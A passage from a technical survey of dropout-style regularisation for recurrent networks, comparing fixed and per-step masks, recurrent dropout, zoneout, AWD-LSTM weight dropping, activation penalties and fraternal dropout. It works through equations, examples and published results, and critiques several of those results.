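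Melis and colleagues challenged the fixed mask. If the network has a separate set of random weights for each time step, all with the same distribution, then r and the prior both become products over the steps, and the KL divergence for T steps is T times the divergence for one. The divergence still reduces to weight decay, but the mask is now resampled at every step. Variational inference is therefore equally compatible with fixed and per-step masks. The fixed mask follows from the additional assumption that a single draw of the weights accounts for the whole sequence, which is a natural modelling choice for a recurrent network but not a necessary one.

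Melis and colleagues also question whether r really serves as an approximation. Normally a more flexible r is better because it can come closer to the posterior, but in variational dropout it might learn to remove the noise, and with it the regularising effect. They therefore derived the same training loss without variational inference, by treating the m_k as ordinary parameters and the mask as noise inside the model. They showed that dropout training improves a lower bound shared by a family of models, because the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average. These models have the same weights but predict differently. Some average the probabilities from many masked passes, and one makes a single pass with no mask. The bound is tightest for the single pass. On the Penn Treebank training data, the average loss fell steadily from 2.878 to 2.731 as they reduced the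 dropout rate at evaluation from its full value to zero.

Averaging many masked passes did better than a single pass on new text, which Melis and colleagues attribute to smoothing, meaning that the average spreads probability more evenly over the vocabulary. In their validation text, averaging lowered the loss on words that occur fewer than 20 times from 9.20 to 8.97, but raised it on the most frequent words from 1.58 to 1.68. To test the explanation, they smoothed the single pass directly by adjusting the softmax temperature, which divides the scores before they enter the softmax. Test perplexity was 58.6 for the plain single pass, 56.5 for averaging and 56.0 for the single pass with the best temperature. If the same holds for Gal and Ghahramani's networks, most of the improvement from 75.2 to 73.4 came from smoothing, and adjusting the temperature would have achieved it without 1,000 masked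 passes.

### Recursive reasoning models

Fixed masks reappeared in September 2026 in models that use recurrence for a different purpose. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) studied networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku by applying one small block of layers many times. The network receives the whole puzzle at the start, and each application refines a draft of the solution without new input.

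Their model has 13.6 million weights. The block is a four-layer Transformer, a type of network in which every position in the input can draw on information from every other. It works on two recurrent states, z_L and z_H, and on the encoded puzzle x. In each cycle the block updates z_L twice and z_H once. Four cycles make a round, and training allows up to 16 rounds, so the block can run 192 times on one puzzle, which gives small errors many chances to build up.

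To prevent this, Shakhvalieva and colleagues restrict how far z_L can move in one update. If F is the block and ‖·‖ the length of a vector, the update at each position is

```
Δ   = F(z_L + z_H + x) - z_L          proposed change
ρ   = ‖Δ‖ / ‖z_L‖                     its relative size
Δ'  = Δ / max(ρ / 0.7, 1)             bounded change
α   = σ(w · (z_H + z_L + x) + b)      gate
z_L ← Norm(z_L + α Δ')
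```

Suppose z_L has length 10 and the proposed change has length 14. The relative size is 1.4, twice the limit of 0.7, so the bound halves the change to 7. The gate is a single number between 0 and 1 for each position. At the start of training it is about 0.5, which reduces the change to about 3.5. Norm then rescales the new state to a standard size. As in an LSTM cell, new content is added to the old, and a gate controls how much is added.

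The program draws this model's dropout masks when a puzzle enters the network, stores them alongside the recurrent states, and applies them in every cycle and round until the puzzle is finished. Different masks cover the encoded puzzle, several places inside the block and, optionally, the two states. Shakhvalieva and colleagues call this recurrence-consistent dropout. They use it because the model applies the same weights repeatedly along a single path, which is close to Gal and Ghahramani's assumption without the Bayesian theory. They cite none of the earlier work on recurrent dropout.

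They also add random noise to x, z_L and z_H at the start of each round. Each entry of a vector u receives normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of between 0.003 and 0.005 times the length of u. Over the 512 entries this adds up to a disturbance of roughly 7% to 11% of the vector's length, so it is less slight than the coefficients suggest. Unlike the dropout masks, the noise is new in each round. (Some state-space models also receive noise on their state, but only on the initial one.)

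Shakhvalieva and colleagues measured the effect of these additions on Sudoku and on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The model receives a grid and a number k, and has to produce the entire grid as it will be after k steps. The additions are cumulative, and each figure is the mean percentage of fully correct answers over three training runs, with the standard deviation:

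| Configuration | Game of Life | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 61.95 ± 3.32 | 97.29 ± 1.06 |
| + gate | 64.24 ± 2.59 | 98.41 ± 0.25 |
| + limit on the size of gradients | 62.41 ± 1.56 | 98.50 ± 0.20 |
| + dropout with fixed masks | 61.82 ± 0.34 | 98.36 ± 0.25 |
| + noise on the puzzle and states | 66.08 ± 0.11 | 98.41 ± 0.21 |

Dropout did not improve accuracy in either domain. On the Game of Life it lowered the mean by 0.59 points, well within the variation between runs. It may have made the runs more alike, since the standard deviation fell from 1.56 to 0.34, but three runs are weak evidence for this. If the true spread had not changed and the results were normally distributed, a fall at least this large would occur by chance in about one in 22 comparisons. On Sudoku the standard deviation rose slightly.

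The evidence for the noise is much stronger. Adding it raised accuracy on the Game of Life by 4.26 points, about twelve times the standard deviation of the runs before it was added. But because the additions are cumulative, the table has no result for noise without dropout, so it cannot show whether dropout contributed to the noise's effect. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the bound on the update.

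The final settings further weaken the case for a fixed mask on the recurrent state. For the Game of Life and Sudoku, the dropout rate on z_L and z_H is zero, and dropout is applied only to the encoded puzzle and inside the block, at rates of 0.1 and 0.01. The states have nonzero rates, of at most 0.025, only for the arithmetic puzzles and the two sets of ARC-AGI puzzles, which test the ability to infer a rule from examples. Shakhvalieva and colleagues did not compare fixed masks with fresh ones in any domain, so their results show what happened when they added dropout but not whether reusing the mask mattered.

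Another method from the same month makes the opposite choice. *Loop Dropout* (2026) concerns looped language models, which also apply one block repeatedly. It keeps the pretrained weights W frozen and trains an adjustment Δ to them that every loop shares. For each training example, an independent draw at each loop decides whether the adjustment applies:

```
h_t = F(h_(t-1); W + g_t Δ),   g_t = 1/q with probability q, otherwise 0
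```

Making a new draw in each loop is safe here because it never sets the recurrent state to zero. A loop without the adjustment still processes the state with the pretrained weights. The draws have to differ between loops to train an adjustment that works in every loop. With a single draw for the whole computation, each example would train the adjustment either in all the loops together or not at all.

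## Dropping the update and keeping the memory: recurrent dropout and zoneout

Dropout noise can also be applied to the updates to a memory instead of its stored contents. In 2016 Semeniuta and colleagues proposed recurrent dropout, which randomly blocks some of the new content that an LSTM would add to its cells. *Zoneout* (Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, 2016) proposed that randomly chosen units skip the whole update and keep their previous values. Both methods clearly improve small language models that have no other regulariser, but they add little to word prediction when a network already has non-recurrent dropout.

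### Why rescaling makes a masked memory fade

Recurrent dropout applies the mask D to the new content g_t:

```
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ D(g_t)
```

When the mask zeroes a cell's update, the cell keeps its old content for that step, scaled by the forget gate. The mask never zeroes the stored value itself, so it is safe to draw a new mask at every step.

The argument for this position starts from the scaling problem in RNNDrop. At test time, the multiplication by q happens at every step, to a value that earlier steps have already multiplied. Semeniuta and colleagues set every gate to 1 to isolate the effect. If the cell starts at zero, its value at test time is

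```
c_t = q (c_(t-1) + g_t) = q g_t + q² g_(t-1) + q³ g_(t-2) + ...
```

At test time, an update made k steps ago has weight q^(k+1). For k = 10, this is 0.0005 at q = 0.5 and 0.042 at q = 0.75. During training, however, cells that the mask does not drop keep every update at full weight, so the network learns to rely on a long memory that it lacks at test time. Inverted dropout moves the problem into training, where an update from ten steps ago becomes 2,048 times too large at q = 0.5.

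If the mask covers only the update, the test-time cell becomes

```
c_t = c_(t-1) + q g_t = c_0 + q (g_1 + g_2 + ... + g_t)
```

and every update has the same weight q, however old it is. (The formula in the paper also multiplies the initial state c_0 by q, which looks like a slip, since the mask never touches it.)

Assuming that all gates equal 1 overstates how much the memory retains, since a real cell also loses content through its forget gate. Semeniuta and colleagues defend the simplification by pointing out that trained gates tend to settle near 0 or 1 and act as switches. They add that the failure does not affect plain recurrent networks, which overwrite their state at every step anyway, or networks with variational dropout, which masks only the inputs to the gates.

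The derivation shows a problem with the test-time rule more than with the fixed mask. With all gates at 1 and one mask per sequence, the cell's average over all masks is q times the sum of the updates, the same as in recurrent dropout. Multiplying by q only once, when the network reads the cell, would match that average. Semeniuta and colleagues did not try this correction.

### The Temporal Order test

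They tested the argument on Temporal Order, a task from the 1997 paper that introduced the LSTM. The network reads a sequence of letters, nearly all of them random Cs and Ds. One A or B appears somewhere in the first third and another in the second third. After the last letter, the network has to name the pair in order (AA, AB, BA or BB), so guessing gives 25%. An LSTM with 256 cells and a dropout rate of 0.5 achieved the following accuracies:

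| Position and schedule of the mask | 15 letters, training | 15 letters, test | 30 letters, training | 30 letters, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory cell, fresh at each step | 100% | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Memory cell, one per sequence | 100% | 25% | 100% | below 25% |
| Previous output h_(t-1), either schedule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New content g_t, either schedule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

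Networks with fixed masks on the cell scored perfectly in training but at chance or worse on the test, as the derivation predicts. In a sequence of 15 letters, the first A or B comes at least ten steps before the prediction, so with the gates at 1, its weight at test time is at most 0.0005.

Fresh masks on the cell caused a different failure, which occurred during training. On sequences of 15 letters, the LSTM needed 10 to 20 times as many iterations as with fixed masks, and on sequences of 30 or more it learned nothing in the time allowed. Its success on the shorter task is surprising, because fresh masks at this rate almost always erase a stored value within ten steps. Presumably the network learned to keep copying the information into other cells.

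Recurrent dropout and variational dropout both passed every version of the test, so the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Recurrent dropout on text

On the Penn Treebank, Semeniuta and colleagues used the same one-layer LSTM with 256 cells as in their tests of the other mask positions. The test perplexities for masks on the new content were as follows:

| Mask on the new content g_t | Without non-recurrent dropout | With non-recurrent dropout |
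|---|---|---|
| None | 125.2 | 89.5 |
| Fresh at each step, rate 0.25 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Fresh at each step, rate 0.5 | 98.0 | 95.5 |
| One per sequence, rate 0.25 | 100.7 | 87.6 |
| One per sequence, rate 0.5 | 96.8 | 101.8 |

Recurrent dropout lowered perplexity by up to 28.4 points when used alone, but by at most 2.5 points when added to non-recurrent dropout, where a rate of 0.5 raised perplexity. Its lead over masks on h_(t-1), comparing the best settings, also shrank from 15.7 points to 1.4. Semeniuta and colleagues note that non-recurrent dropout alone beat every recurrent method alone. For a small word-level model, then, non-recurrent dropout already provides most of the benefit of recurrent dropout. The 1.4-point lead is weak evidence that recurrent dropout puts the mask in a better position, because there is only one score per setting and no measure of variation between training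 runs.

The order reversed in character prediction with 1,024 cells. Recurrent dropout at a rate of 0.25 scored 1.301 bits per character, against 1.326 for non-recurrent dropout and 1.321 for both together. Semeniuta and colleagues attribute this to the longer dependencies in character sequences, since a sentence has several times as many characters as words. Variational dropout scored 1.304, almost as good as recurrent dropout, so the result again supports regularising the recurrent part of the network more than it supports any one method of doing so.

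Recurrent dropout also helped a network label names of people and places in news text. For an LSTM trained on 15-word sequences, it raised the F1 score, which combines the share of names found with the share of labels that were right, from 86.12 to 86.88. The networks with and without recurrent dropout both used non-recurrent dropout.

The preprint's results on classifying whole tweets as positive, negative or neutral show that the method depends on the memory cell. A plain recurrent network has no separate update to mask, so the mask has to cover h_(t-1), its only memory. Plain networks may avoid the scaling failure, but this noise still hurts their performance. At a rate of 0.25, dropout lowered the plain network's score on five of six test sets, by as much as 4.8 points, whereas recurrent dropout raised the LSTM's score on all six.

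### Zoneout

Zoneout replaces the zero in a dropout mask with the unit's previous value. In an LSTM, it can act on the cell, the output or both:

```
c_t = d_c ⊙ c_(t-1) + (1 - d_c) ⊙ (f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ g_t)
h_t = d_h ⊙ h_(t-1) + (1 - d_h) ⊙ o_t ⊙ tanh(f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ g_t)
```

The program draws new masks d_c and d_h at each step. A mask entry of one means "copy" and has probability z_c for cells and z_h for outputs. An entry of zero means "update as usual". (In the general formula that Krueger and colleagues give first, a one means "update".) The second line uses the newly computed cell value even when a unit's cell keeps its old value, so an input can affect the unit's output without changing its cell.

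Three cells are enough to show how zoneout differs from the other methods. Suppose they hold 2, −1 and 4, every forget gate is 0.5, and the gated new content is 2, 1 and −1. An ordinary update gives 3, 0.5 and 1. If the random draw picks out the third cell, and leaving any rescaling aside, the results are:

| Method | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout on the cell | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
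| Recurrent dropout | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Zoneout | 3 | 0.5 | 4 |

Recurrent dropout blocks the new content but not the forgetting, so the third cell falls from 4 to 2. Zoneout blocks both, so the cell stays at 4. If the same cell were picked ten times in a row, recurrent dropout would leave it at 0.004 and zoneout would still leave it at 4. Zoneout applies dropout to the whole change in a unit's value, whereas recurrent dropout applies it only to what the network adds.

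At test time, zoneout uses the average of the mask in place of random draws. With z_c = 0.5, the third cell becomes halfway between 4 and 1, or 2.5. Collecting the terms in the equation for the cell gives

```
c_t = (z_c + (1 - z_c) f_t) ⊙ c_(t-1) + (1 - z_c) i_t ⊙ g_t
```

Averaged zoneout therefore works like an LSTM with higher forget gates and smaller updates. A forget gate of 0.5 becomes 0.75, and the share of a value that remains after ten steps rises from 0.1% to 5.6%. Unlike ordinary dropout, zoneout changes how long the network retains information even when the noise is off.

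Zoneout is closely related to stochastic depth, which Huang and colleagues developed for residual networks. These are feedforward networks in which each layer adds a correction to its input. Stochastic depth skips whole layers at random, so the signal passes on unchanged. The equivalent in a recurrent network is to copy every unit's previous value at once, but then the network misses that step's input completely. In zoneout, each unit is copied or updated at random, independently of the others, so at nearly every step some units take in the input. Krueger and colleagues mention a concurrent study in which stochastic depth and ordinary dropout both did better than zoneout on residual networks, so copying individual units seems to suit recurrent networks in particular.

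### Zoneout on text and scrambled digits

Krueger and colleagues compared regularisers for predicting characters, using a one-layer LSTM with 1,000 cells on the Penn Treebank and one with 2,000 on Text8, a cleaned extract from Wikipedia. The scores are in bits per character:

| Regulariser | Penn Treebank, validation | Penn Treebank, test | Text8, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.466 | 1.356 | 1.408 |
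| Random noise on the weights | 1.507 | 1.344 | 1.367 |
| Stochastic depth | 1.432 | 1.343 | 1.343 |
| Recurrent dropout | 1.396 | 1.286 | 1.401 |
| Zoneout | 1.362 | 1.252 | 1.336 |

Zoneout did best in every column. Its lead over stochastic depth was large on the Penn Treebank but only 0.007 bits on Text8, where recurrent dropout barely helped. The best setting on the Penn Treebank copied half the cells at each step but only 5% of the outputs. Krueger and colleagues think this combination works because a unit rarely copies both its cell and its output (in 2.5% of steps at those rates), so one part carries the past forward while the other responds to the new input. They also suggest that cells tolerate a high rate because a forget gate near 1 has much the same effect as copying. Lower rates helped simpler networks too, cutting the score from 1.53 to 1.41 for gated recurrent units and from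 1.67 to 1.52 for a plain recurrent network.

Zoneout ranks above recurrent dropout only on the basis of Krueger and colleagues' own runs. Semeniuta and colleagues used 1,024 cells, a lower learning rate and training sequences that did not overlap, and obtained 1.338 on validation text with recurrent dropout. That is better than zoneout's 1.362, although their test score of 1.301 is worse than zoneout's 1.252. The validation and test scores are hard to reconcile. In Krueger and colleagues' results, the gap between validation and test scores is exactly 0.110 for no regulariser, recurrent dropout and zoneout, whereas in all but one of Semeniuta and colleagues' results on the same corpus it is between 0.036 and 0.049. Krueger and colleagues also give the best zoneout model's score as 1.27 in their text and 1.252 in their table. Comparisons within each paper are therefore safer than comparisons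 between the two.

For word prediction, Krueger and colleagues added zoneout to Zaremba's large network and kept its non-recurrent dropout. Copying 25% of the cells and 2.5% of the outputs from the previous step lowered test perplexity from 78.4 to 77.4. Zoneout without the non-recurrent dropout was not competitive, which they attributed to the size of the network. They did not retune the other settings, so a better combination may exist.

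Their table of word-level results makes zoneout look much stronger than that, because it also lists 87.0 for recurrent dropout and 114.5 for an unregularised LSTM. The 87.0 and its validation score of 91.6 are identical to Semeniuta and colleagues' result for one layer of 256 cells, and the 114.5 matches Zaremba's network with 200 units per layer. According to the caption, every word-level model has two layers and these results are the group's own, but the numbers almost certainly come from the earlier papers. Only the comparison with 78.4 uses networks of the same size.

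Permuted MNIST is a harder test of memory. The network receives the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time, in a scrambled order that is the same for every image, and then classifies the digit. An LSTM with 100 cells misclassified 10.2% of test images without a regulariser, 7.5% with recurrent dropout and 6.9% with zoneout. (The paper gives the recurrent dropout rate as both 0.15 and 0.5.) Recurrent batch normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard range at each step, reduced the error to 4.6%, and adding zoneout reduced it to 4.1%, the best result at the time.

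### Does copying help the network learn?

Krueger and colleagues offer two explanations for zoneout's benefits. The noise makes the network robust to small disturbances of its state, and copying gives the gradient a clear path back to early steps during backpropagation through time. The gradient measures how much a small change in each value would change the error, and training uses it to correct the network. In an ordinary recurrent network, the gradient usually shrinks with every step back, so the network has trouble learning from distant inputs.

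To test the second explanation, they trained LSTMs on permuted MNIST for one pass through the data and measured how the gradient for the memory cells was distributed over the 784 steps. With zoneout, a larger share of the gradient reached the early steps than with no regulariser, and a much larger share than with dropout on the recurrent connections. But the comparison did not include recurrent dropout, the most similar method. It also covers only one task at one point in training, and does not show whether the difference in gradients caused the lower error.

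A further experiment counts against copying as the main cause. It used one set of zoneout masks, drawn at the start of training, for every example. The network still copied as many values as in ordinary zoneout, in different places at each step, but without noise. It did worse than an unregularised LSTM on both training and validation data. The regularising effect therefore needs the randomness, though copying may also contribute.

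Kholodniak and Prokhorov (2026), in *Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies*, examined learning speed much more thoroughly, in 720 training runs. They trained networks with one layer of 64 units on two tasks. One was to add two marked numbers in a sequence of up to 400, and the other was to recall, after up to 250 steps, which of eight symbols came first. Training data for these tasks never run out or cover every possible case, so overfitting plays no part, and the experiments show only whether a regulariser helps or hinders learning.

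The values of the gates at the start of training mattered far more than the regulariser. With conventional settings, 120 of 360 runs learned their task within 5,000 updates. With chrono initialisation, which starts the units off with a range of memory spans up to the length of the sequence, all 360 did. The regularisers made the most difference in networks with conventional settings, and the clearest contrasts are in gated recurrent units on the recall task. The figures are the number of runs, out of five, that learned it:

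| Regulariser | 30 steps, within 5,000 updates | 45 steps, within 20,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 |
| Dropout on h_(t-1), fresh masks | 0 | 0 |
| Dropout on h_(t-1), fixed masks (variational) | 0 | 5 |
| Dropout on the new content (recurrent dropout) | 0 | 0 |
| Zoneout | 5 | 2 |

(Kholodniak and Prokhorov use the name "recurrent dropout" for fresh masks on h_(t-1) and call Semeniuta's method "update dropout".)

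The results in the first column are consistent with the difference between blocking only new content, as recurrent dropout does, and blocking the whole update, as zoneout does. With conventional settings, a gated recurrent unit starts out replacing about half its state at each step. Under recurrent dropout, the memory of the first symbol still halves at every step, whether or not the mask drops the new content. Zoneout at the rate used, 0.15, raises the average share that a unit keeps from 0.5 to 0.575, which makes the remaining trace about 66 times larger after 30 steps. In the second column, however, zoneout does much worse than no regulariser, and it also slowed learning in several of the addition tasks.

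Kholodniak and Prokhorov's gradient measurements also complicate the original explanation. Zoneout helped distant inputs affect the final state when it acted on the part that carries memory, but an effect of similar size was present before training, because zoneout averages the old value with the new one, as in the test-time equation above. They could not separate this effect from anything the network learned. Under chrono initialisation, zoneout hardly changed the measurement, presumably because units that already keep most of their state gain little from copying. Recurrent dropout did no harm there either, and on the longest recall task it shortened the LSTM's average learning time slightly, from 820 updates to 740, while variational dropout raised it to 1,800.

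These results undermine the idea that a regulariser that preserves the memory also makes long dependencies easier to learn, but they are consistent with the improvements on text, which came from less overfitting. Kholodniak and Prokhorov tried only one rate for each family of methods, and those rates were much lower than the 0.5 that worked best for cells on the Penn Treebank, so the methods might rank differently at other rates.

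### Zoneout in current use

Zoneout is easy to add to existing software. Facebook's *Source code for fairseq.modules.lstm_cell_with_zoneout*, part of a library for sequence models, wraps it around a standard LSTM cell in a few lines. The code applies a single zoneout probability to both the cell state and the output, so a user cannot set the two probabilities a factor of ten apart, as worked best for character-level modeling.

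Kariyappa, Rangappa and colleagues (April 2026), in *Zoneout regularization-gated recurrent unit algorithm on NIDS with class imbalance handling*, used zoneout in a model that detects attacks on computer networks. They chose it over dropout because it preserves the continuity of network traffic from step to step. On one standard collection of traffic records, they report 99.91% accuracy with zoneout and 94.02% with dropout. But they give the same model's accuracy without a regulariser as 92.31% in one table and 98.91% in another, so the gain from zoneout could be 7.6 points or 1.0. They don't state the zoneout rate.

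The choice between copying and updating has also become part of network design, with a learned rule in place of the random draw. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Sparse Selective-Update RNNs for Long-Range Sequence Modeling*, use

```
h_t = (1 - s_t) ⊙ h_(t-1) + s_t ⊙ F(h_(t-1), x_t)
```

where F is any ordinary recurrent update and s_t has a one for each unit that updates and a zero for each that copies. The equation has the same form as zoneout, but the switches stay on at test time and their purpose is to preserve memory, not to add noise. Yin and colleagues describe them as opening for informative events. In their default design, though, the switches depend only on the step number. Each unit adds up sine waves of different frequencies, with learned strengths and phases, and updates whenever the sum is positive.

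Krueger and colleagues had also tried giving units different update rates and schedules, but found no benefit. On permuted MNIST, gated recurrent units reached 98.21% accuracy with learned switches and 92.39% without them. The gain may not come from learning the timing, since fixed sine waves with random settings still gave 97.73%. A slow wave lets a unit copy its value for many steps in a row, which independent random draws rarely do.

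Fixed switches drawn at random gave 10% accuracy, the same as guessing, and so did switches that opened at every third step. The random result looks like a more extreme version of the failure that Krueger and colleagues saw when they fixed their zoneout masks. But a network that reads a third of the pixels in a digit should do much better than guessing, so training probably broke down in both cases. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how much information random copying can preserve.

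## Dropping recurrent weights and penalising activations: the AWD-LSTM

Zoneout and the dropout methods before it add noise to the values an LSTM computes. In *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017) added noise to the recurrent weights instead, along with two penalties on the LSTM's outputs. Their model, the AWD-LSTM, set a record on the Penn Treebank, and removing the weight noise hurt its performance more than removing any other part. A better-tuned LSTM with ordinary dropout later outperformed it. The evidence for regularising the recurrent connections is therefore much stronger than the evidence for dropping weights to do so.

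### DropConnect on the recurrent matrices

The AWD-LSTM applies DropConnect to the four recurrent matrices U_i, U_f, U_o and U_g. The input gate becomes

```
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + (M ⊙ U_i) h_(t-1) + b_i)
```

where M is the mask, and the other gates and the new content change in the same way. The program draws the masks once before it processes a training segment, usually about 70 words long, and every step of the segment uses the same thinned matrices.

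The equation for the memory cell contains no mask, so the noise never erases a stored value directly. Variational dropout doesn't mask the cell either, but it cuts all of a dropped unit's recurrent connections at once. In an AWD-LSTM layer of 1,150 units, weight dropout at the rate of 0.5 that Merity and colleagues used keeps about half of each unit's 4,600 outgoing recurrent weights.

The mask can still affect the memory indirectly, because the forget gate depends on the thinned weights. If the mask lowers a forget gate from 0.99 to 0.95, the share of a stored value that remains after 50 steps falls from 61% to 8%.

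The AWD-LSTM masks the recurrent weights partly for speed. A mask on h_(t-1) or on the cell's update acts inside the LSTM's loop, which rules out fast prebuilt implementations such as Nvidia's cuDNN. A mask on the weights is applied once, before the loop starts. This means that all 40 sequences in a batch share a mask. Sharing a mask regularised too weakly when Wan and colleagues tried it in feedforward networks, but it was evidently strong enough here. The recurrent matrices hold about 11 million of the model's 24 million weights, all of which Zaremba's recipe would leave unmasked.

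### Penalties on the size and movement of the state

The two penalties come from Merity, McCann and Socher (2017), in *Revisiting Activation Regularization for Language RNNs*. Activation regularisation (AR) penalises large outputs, and temporal activation regularisation (TAR) penalises change between steps:

```
AR  = α ‖m ⊙ h_t‖
TAR = β ‖h_t - h_(t+1)‖
```

Here m is the dropout mask on the output, and α and β set the strengths of the two penalties. Training adds both penalties to the prediction error. They apply only to the output of the last layer, and neither includes the memory cell c_t.

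Krueger and Memisevic (2015), in *Regularizing RNNs by Stabilizing Activations*, had already proposed a looser constraint, the norm stabiliser. It penalises change in the length of the state but lets the state turn freely:

```
(β / T) Σ_t (‖h_t‖ - ‖h_(t-1)‖)²
```

A state with two units is enough to compare the penalties. Suppose h_1 is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and no unit is dropped. Leaving out the coefficients and the average over steps, three possible values of h_2 give

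| Second state h_2 | AR, both steps | TAR | Norm stabiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), unchanged | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.8, −0.6), turned by a right angle | 2 | 1.41 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.4), halved | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With the AWD-LSTM's settings of α = 2 and β = 1, the total penalty is 4 + 1.41 = 5.41 for the turn and 4 for leaving the state unchanged.

*Fraternal Dropout* (Żołna, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) uses the squared length, divided by the number of units, in both AR and TAR, following the published code for AR. Squaring makes TAR penalise sudden changes more than gradual ones. Moving the state a distance of 1 in a single jump incurs ten times the penalty of covering that distance in ten equal steps, whereas the penalties would be equal without squaring.

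In an LSTM with two layers of 650 units and non-recurrent dropout, AR alone lowered validation perplexity on the Penn Treebank from 78.4 to 73.0, and TAR alone lowered it to 74.1. Using both lowered test perplexity from 74.8 to 68.9. With 1,500 units per layer, the improvement was only 2.9 points, perhaps because that network already had a higher dropout rate.

The norm stabiliser lowered an LSTM's character-prediction loss from 1.47 to 1.39 bits per character. It was most useful in simple recurrent networks with rectified linear units, where nothing limits the size of the state. After training on 50-step sequences, an unregularised network's activations exploded on longer ones, but with the penalty they stayed stable for 10,000 steps. Plain tanh networks, whose activations cannot explode, did best without the penalty.

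### What each part contributes

The AWD-LSTM also uses word-type dropout, weight decay and fixed dropout masks on its inputs and outputs. Its word vectors have 400 entries instead of 1,150, and the length of the training segments varies at random so that the breaks between them fall in different places. The "A" stands for averaged stochastic gradient descent. Once validation perplexity stops improving, training starts averaging the weights over successive steps, and the average becomes the final model. A second round of averaging then starts from that result.

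Merity and colleagues removed one part at a time. They also tested WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles about twice the size of the Penn Treebank, with three times the vocabulary. Test perplexities were as follows, with the increase over the full model in brackets:

| Part removed | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Weight dropping | 68.9 (+11.6) | 74.9 (+9.1) |
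| Small word vectors | 65.6 (+8.3) | 70.7 (+4.9) |
| Averaging of the weights | 63.7 (+6.4) | 69.7 (+3.9) |
| Word-type dropout | 62.7 (+5.4) | 68.1 (+2.3) |
| Weight decay | 61.0 (+3.7) | 68.7 (+2.9) |
| AR and TAR | 60.3 (+3.0) | 70.1 (+4.3) |
| Variable segment lengths | 58.9 (+1.6) | 66.2 (+0.4) |
| Second round of averaging | 58.8 (+1.5) | 66.0 (+0.2) |

Each increase depends on the other parts of the model and on settings chosen for the full model, so the increases cannot be read as shares of a total. Without weight dropping, a smaller network or a higher dropout rate elsewhere might recover some of the 11.6 points. The table is good evidence that a large LSTM needs some regulariser on its recurrent connections, but it has no row that replaces weight dropping with variational dropout or zoneout, so it does not show whether one kind works better than another.

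AR and TAR mattered less in later work. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales*, by the same three researchers, sets both to zero on all three datasets. It keeps weight dropping at a rate of 0.5 for characters from the Penn Treebank and 0.2 for a Wikipedia extract with 18 times as many characters. The rate is zero for a collection of 103 million words, but that model is a quasi-recurrent network, which has no recurrent matrix to mask.

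Weight dropping reduces overfitting but does not give the LSTM a good long-term memory. Merity and colleagues added a cache that compares the current state with up to a few thousand earlier ones and raises the probability of words that followed similar states. This lowered perplexity to 52.8 on the Penn Treebank and 52.0 on WikiText-2. The cache has no trained weights, and it helped most with "unknown" tokens and with names that recur within an article, so the LSTM had been making poor use of recent words.

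The AWD-LSTM remained a common choice for small datasets. *Low-Resource Language Modelling of South African Languages* (2021) uses it because regularisation matters most when text is scarce, and *Hidden Holes* (2024) still describes it as a state-of-the-art LSTM.

### Penalising disagreement between masks

A trained AWD-LSTM gives very different predictions under different masks. Żołna and colleagues measured a test perplexity of 58.8 with no mask and no second round of averaging, and 89.2 with a single random mask. Averaging 50 masked passes gave 62.1, still worse than with no mask, so the improvement Gal and Ghahramani got from averaging did not carry over to this model.

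Their method, fraternal dropout, reduces the disagreement directly. It runs each training segment through two copies of the network that share their weights but have different masks, and minimises

```
L = (L_1 + L_2) / 2 + κ / (V T) Σ_t ‖s_t - s'_t‖²
```

L_1 and L_2 are the two prediction errors, and s_t and s'_t are the copies' scores for the V vocabulary words before the softmax. T is the number of steps and κ is the strength of the penalty. On average, the squared distance between s_t and s'_t is twice the variance of the scores over random masks. For example, suppose a word scores 3 under one mask and 1 under another, and both masks are equally likely. The variance is 1. Two independent draws give different scores half the time, and those scores differ by 2, so the average squared difference is half of 4, or 2.

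Adding this penalty to the AWD-LSTM in place of AR and TAR lowered test perplexity from 57.3 to 56.8 on the Penn Treebank and from 65.8 to 64.1 on WikiText-2. The Penn Treebank gain could easily be due to chance. When Żołna and colleagues trained the baseline ten times from different random starting weights, without the second round of averaging, the mean perplexity was 58.32 and the best was 58.05. Their single comparable run with fraternal dropout scored 58.0.

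Park, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Dropout for Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced one of the random masks with an adversarial one. Their method starts from a base mask, such as the average mask used at test time, and calculates how strongly each entry of the mask on h_(t-1) affects the predictions over the whole sequence. It then flips the entries that change the predictions most, up to a fixed limit, and penalises the difference between the two sets of predictions. They proved that this penalty is at least a quarter of the fraternal one, but only for random masks within the limit, which was 3% of the mask in their digit experiments.

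The method did best on classifying film reviews, with an error of 6.01% over five runs, against 6.35% for fraternal dropout and 7.04% for variational dropout. Its lead in language modelling was small, at 56.4 on the Penn Treebank and 63.4 on WikiText-2. (The paper's table gives the AWD-LSTM's Penn Treebank score as 58.3 instead of 57.3, which makes the improvement look about twice as large.)

### What the penalties assume about memory

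AR assumes that a good state is small, and TAR assumes that it changes slowly. TAR's assumption suits a topic that lasts for several paragraphs. It also suits a network that tracks whether a quotation is open, since the state has to change only at the quotation marks. It suits a parity task badly. In that task the network reads random bits and outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd, so its answer flips at about half the steps. TAR penalises every flip in the output. The network can reduce the penalty by moving its two states closer together, but then dropout noise makes them easier to confuse.

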